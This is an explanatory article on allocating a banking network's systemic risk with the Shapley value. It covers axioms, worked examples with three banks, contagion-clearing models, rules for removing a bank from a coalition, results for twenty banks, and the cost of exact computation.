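# Dividing a network's risk among its members with the Shapley value: exact computation and approximations

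## How the Shapley value divides a group's risk

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced amount among the members of a group. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together and how they might share it. Each player receives the average amount it adds to the groups the others could form. Banks and financial supervisors have since used the rule to divide losses instead of gains. A firm may want to know how much of its overall risk comes from each business unit, and a supervisor may want to know how much of a banking system's risk comes from each bank.

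### Why risk figures do not add up

Measuring each member's risk alone and adding the results usually gives the wrong total for the group. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) compares the supervisor with a risk controller who must divide an investment firm's risk among its trading desks. Positions on different desks may partly cancel, which makes the firm's risk smaller than the sum of the desks' separate risks. Losses on one desk may also coincide with losses on another or trigger them, and then the risks compound. Work on investment portfolios has mostly dealt with cancellation. Denault's *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, for example, treats allocation as the problem of sharing this diversification gain fairly. In a banking network, compounding matters at least as much, because one bank's failure can cause another's.

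The n parties in the network are its members, and any subset of them is a coalition. The term "coalition" comes from game theory and does not imply any agreement between the banks. The full coalition contains all n members. A risk function v, which game theorists call the characteristic function, gives every coalition S a risk figure v(S), with zero for the empty coalition. A member's standalone risk is the figure for the coalition that contains only that member. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010) point out in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* that any measure of risk will work, provided it gives a figure for every coalition.

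The two most widely used measures are value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability, and expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. The 2010 paper sets VaR at the 99.9% level and takes ES over the worst 0.2% of cases. ES takes into account how large the losses beyond VaR are, which VaR does not, but its estimates from real data are noisier.

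VaR and ES can give different answers about whether combining banks adds risk. Suppose two banks each fail independently with a probability of 4%, and each failure costs 10. At the 95% level each bank's VaR is 0, because it causes a loss in fewer than 5% of cases. But at least one of the two fails in 7.84% of cases, so the VaR of the pair is 10. Over the worst 5% of cases each bank alone has an ES of 8, while the pair has an ES of 10.32, well below the sum of 16. A risk measure is sub-additive if the risk of merged portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. ES, unlike VaR, has this property. Sub-additivity assumes, however, that merging the portfolios doesn't change their losses. If one bank's presence makes another fail, even the ES of the pair can exceed the sum.

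### A chain of three banks

Let v(S) be the loss to outsiders when bank A fails and only the banks in S are present. A's failure costs outsiders 4. If B is present, it falls too and costs another 3. If B and C are both present, C falls after B and costs another 2. Without A nothing happens. (Assume for now that "absent" has a clear meaning, which for real banks takes some work.) The risk function is then

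v(A) = 4, v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) = 0, v(AB) = 7, v(AC) = 4, v(ABC) = 9.

The network's total risk of 9 has to be divided among its three banks. Their standalone risks are 4, 0 and 0, which leaves 5 unassigned. Their leave-one-out contributions, found by removing one bank at a time from the full network, are 9, 5 and 2, which sum to 16. Tarashev and colleagues criticize both methods in their 2009 article for missing some of the effects members have on one another.

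Under Shapley's rule, the members join one at a time, in every possible order. The change in v when a member joins is its marginal contribution to the coalition it joins.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 37/6 | 13/6 | 4/6 |

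The shares are about 6.17, 2.17 and 0.67. Every row sums to 9, so the averages do too.

For n members, write $P_i^\pi$ for the set of members that come before member i in the order $\pi$. The Shapley value of i is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\right].$$

Many orders repeat the same subtraction. B adds 5 to the pair A and C whichever of them came first. So fix a coalition S that has s members and does not include i. Its members can line up ahead of i in s! ways, and the other n − s − 1 members can line up behind i in (n − s − 1)! ways. Member i therefore finds exactly S in place in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, and collecting equal terms gives the second form:

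$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

For bank A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for B alone and C alone, and 1/3 for the pair BC. The weighted sum of A's marginal contributions is 4/3 + 7/6 + 4/6 + 9/3 = 37/6, as before.

Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size s that the other members can form. The Shapley value therefore averages a member's marginal contributions within each coalition size, then averages the results across sizes. Bank A adds 4 to the empty coalition, an average of 5.5 to a coalition of one other bank, and 9 to a coalition of two, and the mean of these is again 37/6. A member's standalone risk and its leave-one-out contribution each carry a weight of 1/n, so together they make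 up two thirds of the weight in a network of three members but only a tenth in a network of 20.

### The same shares from interactions

The answer is quicker to compute when we know where the risk comes from. The interaction of a set of members is the part of a coalition's risk that arises only when all of them are present. For a set T, it equals v(T) minus the interactions of all smaller sets inside T. A single member's interaction is its standalone risk. The chain has three nonzero interactions: 4 for A alone, 3 for A and B, and 2 for all three banks.

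Now split each of these equally among the members of its set:

- A gets 4 + 3/2 + 2/3 = 37/6
- B gets 3/2 + 2/3 = 13/6
- C gets 2/3 = 4/6

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) gives the general formula for any risk function, in which a member's share is the sum of c(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain it, where c(T) is the interaction of T and |T| is the number of members in T. The formula holds because the interaction of T appears when the last member of T joins, and each member of T is last equally often over all joining orders.

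Interactions can be negative. In the example of the two independent banks, the ES of the pair is 5.68 less than the sum of their standalone figures. Each bank receives half of that reduction, so each has a share of 5.16.

Tarashev and colleagues argue that the method is fair because of this equal split. The split implies that B's presence raises A's share by as much as A's presence raises B's. In the chain, A's share rises by 13/6, from 4 in a network without B to 37/6 with B. B's share rises by the same amount, from 0 without A to 13/6 with A.

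### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable recipe among several. Shapley's 1953 theorem is the reason it has a special standing. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, states the theorem with four axioms, which read as follows for risk:

1. Adding up: the members' shares sum exactly to the risk of the full coalition.
2. Symmetry: two members that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
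3. Zero for a member that adds nothing: if a member's marginal contribution to every coalition is zero, so is its share.
4. Additivity: if one risk function is the sum of two others, each member's share under it is the sum of that member's shares under the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Game theorists call the adding-up axiom "efficiency", but the 2010 paper by Tarashev and colleagues calls it "additivity" and the fourth axiom "linearity". According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, Shapley used three axioms, combining adding up and the zero rule into one.

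The interactions make the proof short. The chain's risk function is the sum of a part worth 4 whenever A is present, a part worth 3 whenever A and B are both present, and a part worth 2 when all three members are present. In the part worth 3, C adds nothing and gets zero. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and since the shares must add up to 3, each gets 1.5. The same argument determines the shares in the other two parts. By additivity, each member's total share is the sum of its shares in the three parts, which gives the shares found above. Every risk function can be broken up this way, so only one rule satisfies the axioms.

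The requirement that the shares add up to the total risk is hard to give up if they are to become capital charges or insurance premiums that must cover the whole. It matters less to a supervisor who only wants to know how much safer the system would be without one particular bank, because leave-one-out contributions don't have to sum to the total.

Symmetry can give two banks equal shares even when they play different roles in a cascade. In the chain, A's failure causes B to fail, yet the two split the resulting 3 evenly, because the risk function records only that the loss requires both banks, not which one started it. Anyone who thinks the bank that starts a cascade should bear a larger share than a bank that passes it on has to add that judgement separately, for instance by splitting interactions with unequal weights, and so give up symmetry.

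The zero rule is the least controversial, provided it is applied only to members that add no risk to any group they join. C has no risk on its own, but it adds 2 when it joins A and B, so the rule does not give it a zero share.

Additivity has drawn the most criticism. Serrano regards it as the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that makes the solution simple to compute. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, interprets it more favorably as meaning that if chance will decide which of two equally likely games the players face, the value of the prospect is the average of the two games' values. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about models. A supervisor who gives 60% credence to one model of the banking system and 40% to another can compute the shares under each and average them with those weights, which Tarashev and colleagues count among the method's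 advantages.

Additivity is poorly suited to merging portfolios. Suppose each bank has a loan book and a trading book, with one risk function for the loans and another for the trades. The risk of both books together is generally not the sum of the two functions, because combining the books diversifies away some of the risk. Csóka and Pintér (2014), in *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation*, conclude that additivity is not a natural requirement for a risk allocation. It applies to merged portfolios only when the portfolios for each coalition rise and fall together.

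The Shapley value can be derived without this axiom, which weakens the objection. Young replaces both additivity and the zero rule with a monotonicity condition: if a member's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its share must not fall. For risk, this means that a bank that comes to add less risk to every coalition must not face a higher charge, which is a sensible incentive. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with symmetry and adding up. Such a theorem can hold for risk functions in general and fail for a narrower class, so Csóka and Pintér checked the class that arises from coherent risk measures and found that it holds there too. Coherent measures are sub-additive and meet three further consistency conditions; they include ES but not VaR.

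Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, kept additivity but reduced the range of hypothetical cases it must cover. He proved that the axioms need apply only to functions built by adding and subtracting restrictions of the actual risk function to smaller sets of members. Hart describes a construction, due to Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that needs no comparison between risk functions. It assigns each coalition a number, its potential, with zero for the empty coalition, and requires that the drops in potential from removing each member separately sum to the coalition's risk. These conditions determine every potential. In the chain, the potential is 4 for A, 5.5 for AB, 4 for AC, 37/6 for ABC and zero for the rest. Removing A from the full network lowers the potential by 37/6, removing B by 13/6 and removing C by 4/6. These drops are the Shapley shares, derived here without additivity.

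The Shapley value can leave some members better off outside the group, as an example from Csóka and Pintér shows. Three divisions of a firm measure risk by the worst outcome over seven equally likely states. Divisions 1 and 2 together are sure of a profit of at least 1, and so is the whole firm. The Shapley value credits those two divisions with only 5/6 between them, so they would do better on their own. Csóka and Pintér prove that, for coherent risk measures, no rule can always prevent such defections while also treating equal members equally and meeting Young's monotonicity condition. This is a serious defect for business units that bargain over capital, but it matters less for a contagious network. In the chain, the standalone risks sum to 4 and the total risk is 9, so no division of the total could keep every bank's share at or below its standalone risk.

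### Members with negative shares

No bank in the chain can have a negative share, because no bank's arrival lowers the loss. In other groups, an arrival often lowers the loss. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) mention an insurer that sells both annuities, which cost more when customers live long, and death benefits, which cost more when they die early. Each line of business can look risky on its own, but the death benefits hedge the annuities.

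Suppose annuity losses have a standard deviation of 10, death-benefit losses have a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between them is −0.6. With variance as the risk function, the death benefits alone have a risk of 16. Adding them to the annuities lowers the variance from 100 to 68, a marginal contribution of −32. The death benefits' share is the average of 16 and −32, which is −8. Because the shares must sum to the insurer's total risk of 68, the annuities' share is 76, which is more than the total.

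When variance is the risk measure, a member's Shapley share equals the covariance of its loss with the total loss. The share is therefore negative for a member that tends to gain when the group as a whole loses, however volatile that member is by itself. Hagan and colleagues derive this formula and credit it to *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016).

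The sign of a member's share also depends on the risk measure. If standard deviation replaces variance in the insurance example, the death benefits add 4 alone and −1.75 when they join the annuities, so their share becomes about +1.12. Hagan and colleagues found the same shift in a simulation with 25 assets, where they estimated the shares by random sampling. Three assets had negative shares of the variance, at about −284, −222 and −529. Under standard deviation, the first two shares were slightly positive, at 0.5 and 0.1, and only the third stayed negative, at −1.0. A group that intends to pay members for hedging therefore needs to choose its risk measure first. The payment also depends on which other members are in the group, because without the annuities the death benefits only add risk.

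### From game theory to banking systems

The Shapley value moved from game theory into finance through work on portfolio management. Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out the conditions for a coherent risk measure in 1999, and two years later Denault built on them with axioms for allocating risk capital within a firm. Denault preferred the Aumann-Shapley value, which is related to the Shapley value but allows a fraction of an activity to join a coalition. In 2002, Koyluoglu and Stoker used the Shapley value itself to divide the variance of a portfolio's losses, averaging each exposure's contribution over all the sub-portfolios it could belong to.

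The financial crisis gave supervisors a reason to take up the Shapley value. In September 2008 the US authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its failure would harm others, whereas the Bank of England had let the merchant bank Barings fail in 1995 because it expected no material effect on other banks. Such judgements need a measure of how much one institution matters to the whole system. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, proposed the Shapley value in their 2009 article and applied it to 20 large internationally active institutions. Their 2010 paper worked out the theory for VaR and ES. The journal version, *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016), shows that, all else equal, a bank's share of the risk grows more than in proportion to its size.

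The model behind the 2010 calculations treats the banking system as a portfolio. A common shock can make several banks fail at once, but one bank's failure cannot cause another's, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Leaving out these domino effects makes the risk function easy to evaluate, because each bank's own losses follow the same distribution whichever other banks are present. This does not hold in the chain of A, B and C, where B loses nothing if A is absent.

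## Measuring the risk of part of a network

Computing the Shapley value requires a risk figure for every coalition, but only the full coalition exists, so the figures have to come from a model. In the chain of A, B and C, the figures for AB, AC and the other partial coalitions describe networks that have never been observed. A system of 20 banks has 1,048,576 coalitions, and *Measurement and Internalization of Systemic Risk in a Global Banking Network* (2014) counts 2^182 for the banking systems of 182 countries.

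For an investment portfolio, v(S) is easy to compute. An analyst simulates the losses on every position once and stores them in a table, with a row for each scenario and a column for each position. The analyst then adds up the columns that belong to S and takes the ES of the sums. The 2010 calculations by Tarashev and colleagues, which leave out contagion, could work this way.

With contagion, the columns change from one coalition to the next. The analyst therefore needs a model of how failures spread and a rule that determines the remaining banks' balance sheets when a bank is removed.

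### Following a shock through the network

Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, extended the method to banks that lend to one another. Each bank in their model has claims on non-banks and on other banks, and owes money to both. For any one coalition, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw a shock to each bank's claims on non-banks. The shock to bank i is $X_i=\rho_i M+\sqrt{1-\rho_i^2}\,Z_i$, where M is common to all banks, $Z_i$ affects bank i alone, and a higher $\rho_i$ makes the bank more likely to fail together with others.
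2. Find the banks whose assets are now worth less than their debts. These are the first defaults.
3. Run a clearing procedure to find the banks that survived the shock but fail because other banks cannot pay them.
4. Add up what the failed banks' non-bank creditors lose.
5. Repeat for a million sets of shocks, and average the losses at or above the 99th percentile. This is the coalition's ES.

The third step is circular, because what one bank can pay depends on what others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this by looking for a set of payments that are all consistent with one another. In the notation of *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019), with the total debt of bank i written as $\bar p_i$, the payments must satisfy

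$$p_i=\min\Big(\bar p_i,\;c_i+\sum_j \Pi_{ji}\,p_j\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the total that bank i pays, $c_i$ is the value of its assets outside the network, and $\Pi_{ji}$ is the fraction of bank j's payments that goes to bank i. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. Eisenberg and Noe proved that such payments always exist and that they are unique under mild conditions.

Their algorithm, which *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) summarises, starts by assuming that no bank defaults. Any bank that cannot pay its debts even then must default in the final answer. The algorithm marks those banks as defaulters, recomputes the payments, and checks whether the lower payments cause any other bank to default. It stops when a round produces no new default. According to *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (2009), this takes at most n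 steps.

To use the chain as an example, we give its banks the balance sheets below, which reproduce the losses of 4, 3 and 2. We follow Drehmann and Tarashev in assuming that each bank pays outsiders before it pays other banks, whereas the formula above splits each bank's payments in fixed proportions.

| Bank | Outside assets | Claim on a bank | Debt to outsiders | Debt to a bank | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
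| A | 28 | none | 20 | 7 to B | 1 |
| B | 17 | 7 on A | 20 | 3 to C | 1 |
| C | 8 | 3 on B | 10 | none | 1 |

A shock now cuts A's assets from 28 to 16. In the first round, every bank expects to be paid in full. A has 16 against debts of 27, so it defaults. B appears solvent because its assets of 24, including the 7 A owes it, exceed its debts of 23. In the second round, A's outside creditors take all 16 and B gets nothing, so B has only 17 and defaults. In the third round, B's outside creditors take the 17, which leaves C with 8 against debts of 10. All three banks have now failed, and outside creditors have lost 4 at A, 3 at B and 2 at C.

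The total excludes B's loss on its loan to A. Drehmann and Tarashev take the position of a supervisor who cares about losses to the rest of the economy, and adding interbank losses would count the same money twice. The 7 that A fails to pay B wipes out B's equity of 1 and C's equity of 1. Outsiders bear the other 5, which the total already includes as the 3 lost at B and the 2 lost at C.

Drehmann and Tarashev also assume that bankruptcy costs take 20% of the value of a failed bank's debts. Such costs can produce more than one consistent set of payments. Two banks that owe each other money may both be able to pay if each expects the other to pay, but both fail if each expects the other to fail, because the bankruptcy costs then use up the money. The convention is to choose the highest payments, which leave every bank with the most equity it could have.

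### Removing a bank

To take a bank out of a coalition, Drehmann and Tarashev replace the remaining banks' claims on it with a risk-free asset and their debts to it with borrowing from outside the system. The removed bank's failure then can't hurt the remaining banks, and their books still balance.

Without A, B holds a safe 7 in place of its loan to A. B then has assets of 24 and debts of 23, so neither B nor C fails and v(BC) is zero. Without B, A owes its 7 to an outside lender and C holds a safe 3. The outside lender loses its 7, but the loss formula gives each bank the same amount of non-bank debt in every coalition, so the only loss that counts is the 4 at A. Without C, both A and B fail and outsiders lose 7. The rule thus yields exactly the risk function of the chain, and shares of about 6.17 for A, 2.17 for B and 0.67 for C.

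Write $L_i^S$ for the loss of bank i's outside creditors when only the banks in S are present. Drehmann and Tarashev's risk function is

$$v(S)=E\Big[\sum_{i\in S}L_i^S\;\Big|\;\text{the worst 1\% of cases for } S\Big].$$

Both the losses and the choice of worst cases depend on S. The contribution approach assigns each bank its Shapley value under this risk function. If a loan between two banks raises the system's risk, the increase appears only when both banks are present, so the lender and borrower split it equally. The participation approach, which measures only each bank's losses in the full network's worst cases, assigns this extra risk to the lender.

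The removal rule compares each bank with a perfectly safe replacement. Adding a bank to a coalition therefore never helps the others, because their claims on it were already risk-free. Losses never fall as a coalition grows, so no bank's share can be negative. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the damage a bank can do, but a sound bank that keeps a weaker lender or borrower out of the market gets no credit for it.

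### Leaving an absent bank's damage in place

Another option is to delete the absent bank and leave the other banks' books as they are. In the chain, deleting A would leave B with 17 in assets against 23 in debts. B would fail because the deletion had removed some of its assets, even though nothing bad had happened to it.

Gauthier, Lehar and Souissi (2010), in *Macroprudential Regulation and Systemic Capital Requirements*, wanted to avoid such holes, a reason they gave when explaining their leave-one-out measure. Their Shapley calculation works the same way. They simulated the full network once and stored each bank's losses. For any coalition, they added up its members' stored losses and picked out the worst cases of the sum. In the formula above, this replaces $L_i^S$ with $L_i^N$, where N is the full coalition, while the worst cases still change with S.

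This method needs only one simulation, but it leaves part of an absent bank's risk in the network. In the chain, B's stored loss is 3, and B keeps that loss in coalitions without A, even though A's failure was its only cause. The risk figures become v(A) = 4, v(B) = 3 and v(C) = 2, and every larger coalition's figure is the sum of its members' figures, so the shares are also 4, 3 and 2. The method therefore assigns the losses that A caused at B and C to those two banks rather than to A.

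Drehmann and Tarashev object to the method on these grounds. In one of their nine-bank test networks, its shares differed from those of the contribution approach by a third on average. Their removal rule is the right one for finding which banks cause contagion, because the stored losses only show how the losses that banks suffer in the existing network combine.

Gauthier and colleagues wanted to set capital requirements for the six largest Canadian banks, which held 90.3% of the country's banking assets. Their model includes contagion through interbank claims and fire sales, in which banks short of capital sell assets and push down prices for everyone. They ran a million scenarios and set v(S) to the 5,000th largest loss, or to the average of the 5,000 largest.

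They also found that one round of allocation is not enough, because a bank that receives a larger share and has to hold more capital becomes less likely to fail, which changes the risk function. They recalculated the shares until each bank's capital matched its share, which took about 20 rounds. A December 2010 version, *Macroprudential capital requirements and systemic risk*, reports that the adjustment after one round can differ from the final one by a factor of more than three.

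The reallocation cut both the banks' default probabilities and the probability of a systemic crisis by about 25%, without increasing total capital. But in the December version, all five allocation methods compared, including some that don't use the Shapley value, worked almost equally well. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for any particular way of defining a coalition.

In *Systemic Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogenous Asset Markets*, Bluhm and Krahnen (2014) keep an absent bank in the network but give it unlimited liquid assets, as if the government had guaranteed it. The bank cannot fail and never has to sell assets into a falling market. In the chain, this rule gives the same figures as Drehmann and Tarashev's. It also makes a bank's marginal contribution easy to interpret, as the extra risk from withdrawing that bank's guarantee.

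Bluhm and Krahnen also question whether a bank's share of the risk should determine its capital. In their model of three banks, the capital levels that best protect the system generally differ from the banks' contributions to its risk. A supervisor could then use the shares to set a charge, but would have to work out capital requirements separately.

A removal rule must also set the value of the safe asset that replaces a loan. A safe asset worth 7 is worth more than a loan of 7 to a bank that may default, so replacing one with the other makes the lender richer. Bluhm and Krahnen report that in the 2012 journal version of their study, Gauthier and colleagues instead tried safe assets worth the loan's market value and got qualitatively the same results.

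### Twenty banks and three possible networks

Drehmann and Tarashev applied the contribution approach to 20 large international banks, running the clearing procedure for every coalition. They took balance sheets for the end of 2009 from the Bankscope database, and default probabilities and correlations from the credit analysis firm Moody's KMV. The default probabilities averaged 0.6% a year, with a median of 0.25%. Loans to banks made up about 10% of assets on average, and deposits from banks about 10% of liabilities.

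Public data show how much each bank lends to and borrows from other banks in total, but not which banks it deals with, so Drehmann and Tarashev had to fill in the 380 possible links. In one version, they spread each bank's lending and borrowing as evenly as possible over the others. For another, they generated 225 random alternatives and chose the one that differed most from the even network. In this concentrated network, 287 of the 380 links are zero. They also ran the model with no interbank links.

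The table gives the system's ES and the exact shares of seven banks. All are percentages of system size, which is the 20 banks' total debt to non-banks.

| | No links | Evenly spread links | Concentrated links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system (ES) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Bank N | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Bank M | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Bank K | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bank R | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Bank C | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
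| Bank F | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Bank G | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Interbank links raise total risk by about a third. How those links are distributed hardly affects the total, which is 4.30% in the even network and 4.37% in the concentrated one. When links are concentrated, a failing bank causes larger losses for each of its lenders but has fewer lenders, and these two effects roughly cancel.

Individual banks' shares can change a great deal. Bank K's share rises by two thirds, from 0.15 to 0.25, mainly because its larger loans to fewer banks more than double its chance of failing by contagion. Bank G's share falls by two thirds, because in the concentrated network it happens to lend to safer banks. Bank C becomes slightly less likely to fail by contagion, yet its share rises by a third. Drehmann and Tarashev attribute this rise to C's borrowing, because C's failure does more damage to its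 lenders in the concentrated network.

These shares are exact because the calculation covers every coalition, but their accuracy depends on the data about who owes whom. A supervisor who knew only the balance-sheet totals could not tell whether to charge K for 0.15 or 0.25. The true network might also produce shares outside the range of these two versions.

The largest contributors are less sensitive to the choice of network. The seven banks with the largest shares are the same in both networks, in the same order, and the biggest change among them is N's drop from 0.60 to 0.56. Their shares come mostly from their own risk of failure, which the network does not affect. Totals may therefore be enough to identify the most important banks, but setting charges for the others requires data on individual loans.

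Even a complete list of loans may leave out important links. The 20-bank data contain no off-balance-sheet positions such as derivatives. Gauthier and colleagues had data on derivatives and on the banks' shareholdings in one another, and found that leaving out these links gave very different estimates of individual banks' risk.

### Counting only the orders in which banks could fail

*Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison, 2012) replaces the size of losses with a threshold, so that a crisis occurs when the failed banks hold more than a set fraction of the system's assets. It also drops the assumption that all orders of failure are equally likely. If two banks hold the same assets, the one with less capital will fail first, so averaging over the opposite order makes little sense.

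A coalition in this framework is the set of banks that have failed so far. Its risk is 1 if those failures are enough to cause a crisis and 0 otherwise. Banks outside the coalition are still in the network but have not failed yet, so there is no need to model the network with a bank removed. For each order of failure, the bank whose failure tips the system into crisis scores 1 and the others score 0. A bank's share is its average score across the orders, so the shares sum to 1.

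Their main example has three banks:

| Bank | Domestic assets | Foreign assets | Capital | Share of system assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 44.8% |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 17 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 34.5% |

With a threshold of 50%, a crisis occurs when any two banks fail, so the second bank to fail always triggers it. The ordinary Shapley value would give each bank a third of the risk. Garratt and colleagues instead derive the order of failure from the mix of domestic and foreign losses. The bank whose loss is largest relative to its capital fails first. They represent the mix as a direction between 0 and 90 degrees and treat all directions as equally likely.

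When foreign losses dominate, the order is 3, 2, 1. As domestic losses grow, it becomes 3, 1, 2, then 1, 3, 2, and finally 1, 2, 3. These four orders cover 19.3, 33.9, 18.1 and 18.7 degrees. The two orders that begin with bank 2 never occur. Each bank's share is the fraction of the 90 degrees in which it comes second. This is (19.3 + 18.7)/90, or 0.42, for bank 2, 0.38 for bank 1 and 0.20 for bank 3.

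The shares depend heavily on the threshold. If the threshold falls to 20%, the first failure is enough to cause a crisis, and bank 2's share drops from the highest of the three to zero. The shares also depend on which banks are in the network. When Garratt and colleagues add a fourth, weakly capitalised bank and keep the threshold at 50%, the shares become 0.79, 0.21, 0 and 0. When they then add interbank loans so that the fourth bank's failure brings down all the others, that bank's share rises from 0 to 1.

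These shares measure how often a bank tips the system into crisis, but not how likely a crisis is. They are well suited to searching for dangerous combinations of failures, as Garratt and colleagues suggest, but would be a poor basis for a charge. A very weak bank tends to fail before the threshold is near, so its weakness can lower its share. The method also fails to satisfy symmetry, since the three banks in the example contribute equally to every coalition but receive different shares.

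### Capital formulas that fail for some coalitions

An analyst can apply a regulatory capital rule to a coalition of trades by setting all other positions to zero and recalculating. This seems to avoid the removal problem, but Sui and Tang (2026), in *RiskTrace*, studied eleven rules for capital, collateral and related charges in this way and found that some are undefined for certain coalitions.

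One of the eleven is ISDA SIMM, the derivatives industry's standard model for the collateral that two parties post against future losses on their trades. It combines positions under a square root, using prescribed correlations. Sui and Tang constructed a case with three positions of size 1, each with a correlation of −3/4 to the other two, and an uncorrelated fourth position of size 2. For the full portfolio, the figure under the root is

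$$1+1+1+4-2\cdot 3\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac52.$$

Without the fourth position, the quantity under the square root is −3/2, which has no real square root. Actual losses cannot produce this result, because three quantities cannot all have pairwise correlations of −3/4. But a formula with prescribed correlations may violate that limit.

The Basel Committee's standardised approach to market risk can have the same problem even when it starts with valid correlations. Its high-correlation scenario multiplies the correlations by 1.25 and caps them at 1. Sui and Tang start with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.63, which become 1, 1 and 0.7875. These can't all hold, because two quantities that are each perfectly correlated with a third must also be perfectly correlated with each other. In their example, a portfolio of four trades has a valid capital figure, but removing one trade leaves −17/40 under the square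 root.

Sui and Tang therefore limit the Shapley value for these two rules to portfolios in which every coalition has a defined figure. A valid figure for the whole portfolio does not guarantee that the Shapley value exists. Sui and Tang's results concern the formulas as written, and they do not claim that a bank's live system would behave identically.

Other formulas must be modified before they can be applied to every coalition. The Basel internal-models approach includes ratios that become 0/0 when a coalition has no positions of a certain type. Sui and Tang describe two conventions for handling this. The first sets the undefined terms to zero, and the shares then sum to the portfolio's capital minus the capital that the formula assigns to an empty portfolio. The second uses the standardised capital figure for such coalitions and sets the empty portfolio's capital to zero, so the shares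 sum to the portfolio's full capital.

An empty portfolio can have a positive charge even when every figure is defined, because some rules include fixed items that do not depend on current trades. In an example with two trades, Sui and Tang calculate a charge of 2 for no trades, 4 for the first trade alone, 3 for the second alone and 6 for both. The Shapley shares are 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to 4. The firm would owe the remaining 2 even if it held no trades, so a separate rule is needed to allocate it.

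## Computing the exact value and what it costs

Once a model has given a risk figure for every coalition, calculating the Shapley value takes only simple arithmetic. Nearly all of the computation goes into producing the risk figures.

### An algorithm for any risk function

A program can number the coalitions by giving each member one binary digit. In the chain of three banks, A counts as 1, B as 2 and C as 4, and a coalition's number is the sum for its members. For n members, the numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1 list every coalition exactly once.

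| Number | Binary | Coalition | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | empty | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | A | 4 |
| 2 | 010 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 011 | AB | 7 |
| 4 | 100 | C | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | AC | 4 |
| 6 | 110 | BC | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | ABC | 9 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each number from 1 to 2^n − 1, run the risk model on the coalition with that number and store the result.
2. For each member, go through the numbers in which that member's digit is 0. Adding the member's count gives the number of the same coalition with the member included. The difference between the two stored figures is a marginal contribution.
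3. Multiply each marginal contribution by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where s is the number of ones in the smaller number's binary form, and add up the results.

For B, the pairs of numbers are 0 and 2, 1 and 3, 4 and 6, and 5 and 7. The differences are 0, 3, 0 and 5, and the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weighted sum is 3/6 + 5/3 = 13/6, the share found earlier.

Storing the table takes eight bytes per coalition, which comes to 8.6 gigabytes for 30 members and 8.8 terabytes for 40. A program can avoid this by collecting all the terms that contain the same risk figure:

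$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,v(S)\;-\;\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,v(S).$$

Here s is the number of members in S. Each v(S) now appears once in each member's formula. The program computes v(S), adds it with the right weight to the running totals of the members in S, subtracts it from the totals of the others, and discards it. Several computers can also work on different coalitions at once, because no v(S) depends on another.

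The result is exact in that it covers every coalition, but errors in the risk figures still carry over into the shares. If every figure is accurate to within an amount e, every marginal contribution is accurate to within 2e, and so is every share, because a share is a weighted average of marginal contributions. Checking that the shares sum to v of the full coalition will reveal a mistake in the weights but not in the risk model, because the shares add up to that total whatever figures the model produces for the smaller coalitions.

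### Orders, marginal contributions and risk calculations

Estimates of the computation required differ widely because they count different things. The definition averages over n! orders, which contain n × 2^(n−1) distinct marginal contributions, since each of the n members can join 2^(n−1) coalitions of the others. Each marginal contribution requires two risk figures, but each figure is used in n marginal contributions. A program that reuses the figures therefore runs the risk model only 2^n − 1 times, once for each non-empty coalition. For the three-member chain, the three counts are 6, 12 and 7.

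| Members | Orders | Marginal contributions | Risk calculations | Time at one second per risk calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 5,120 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
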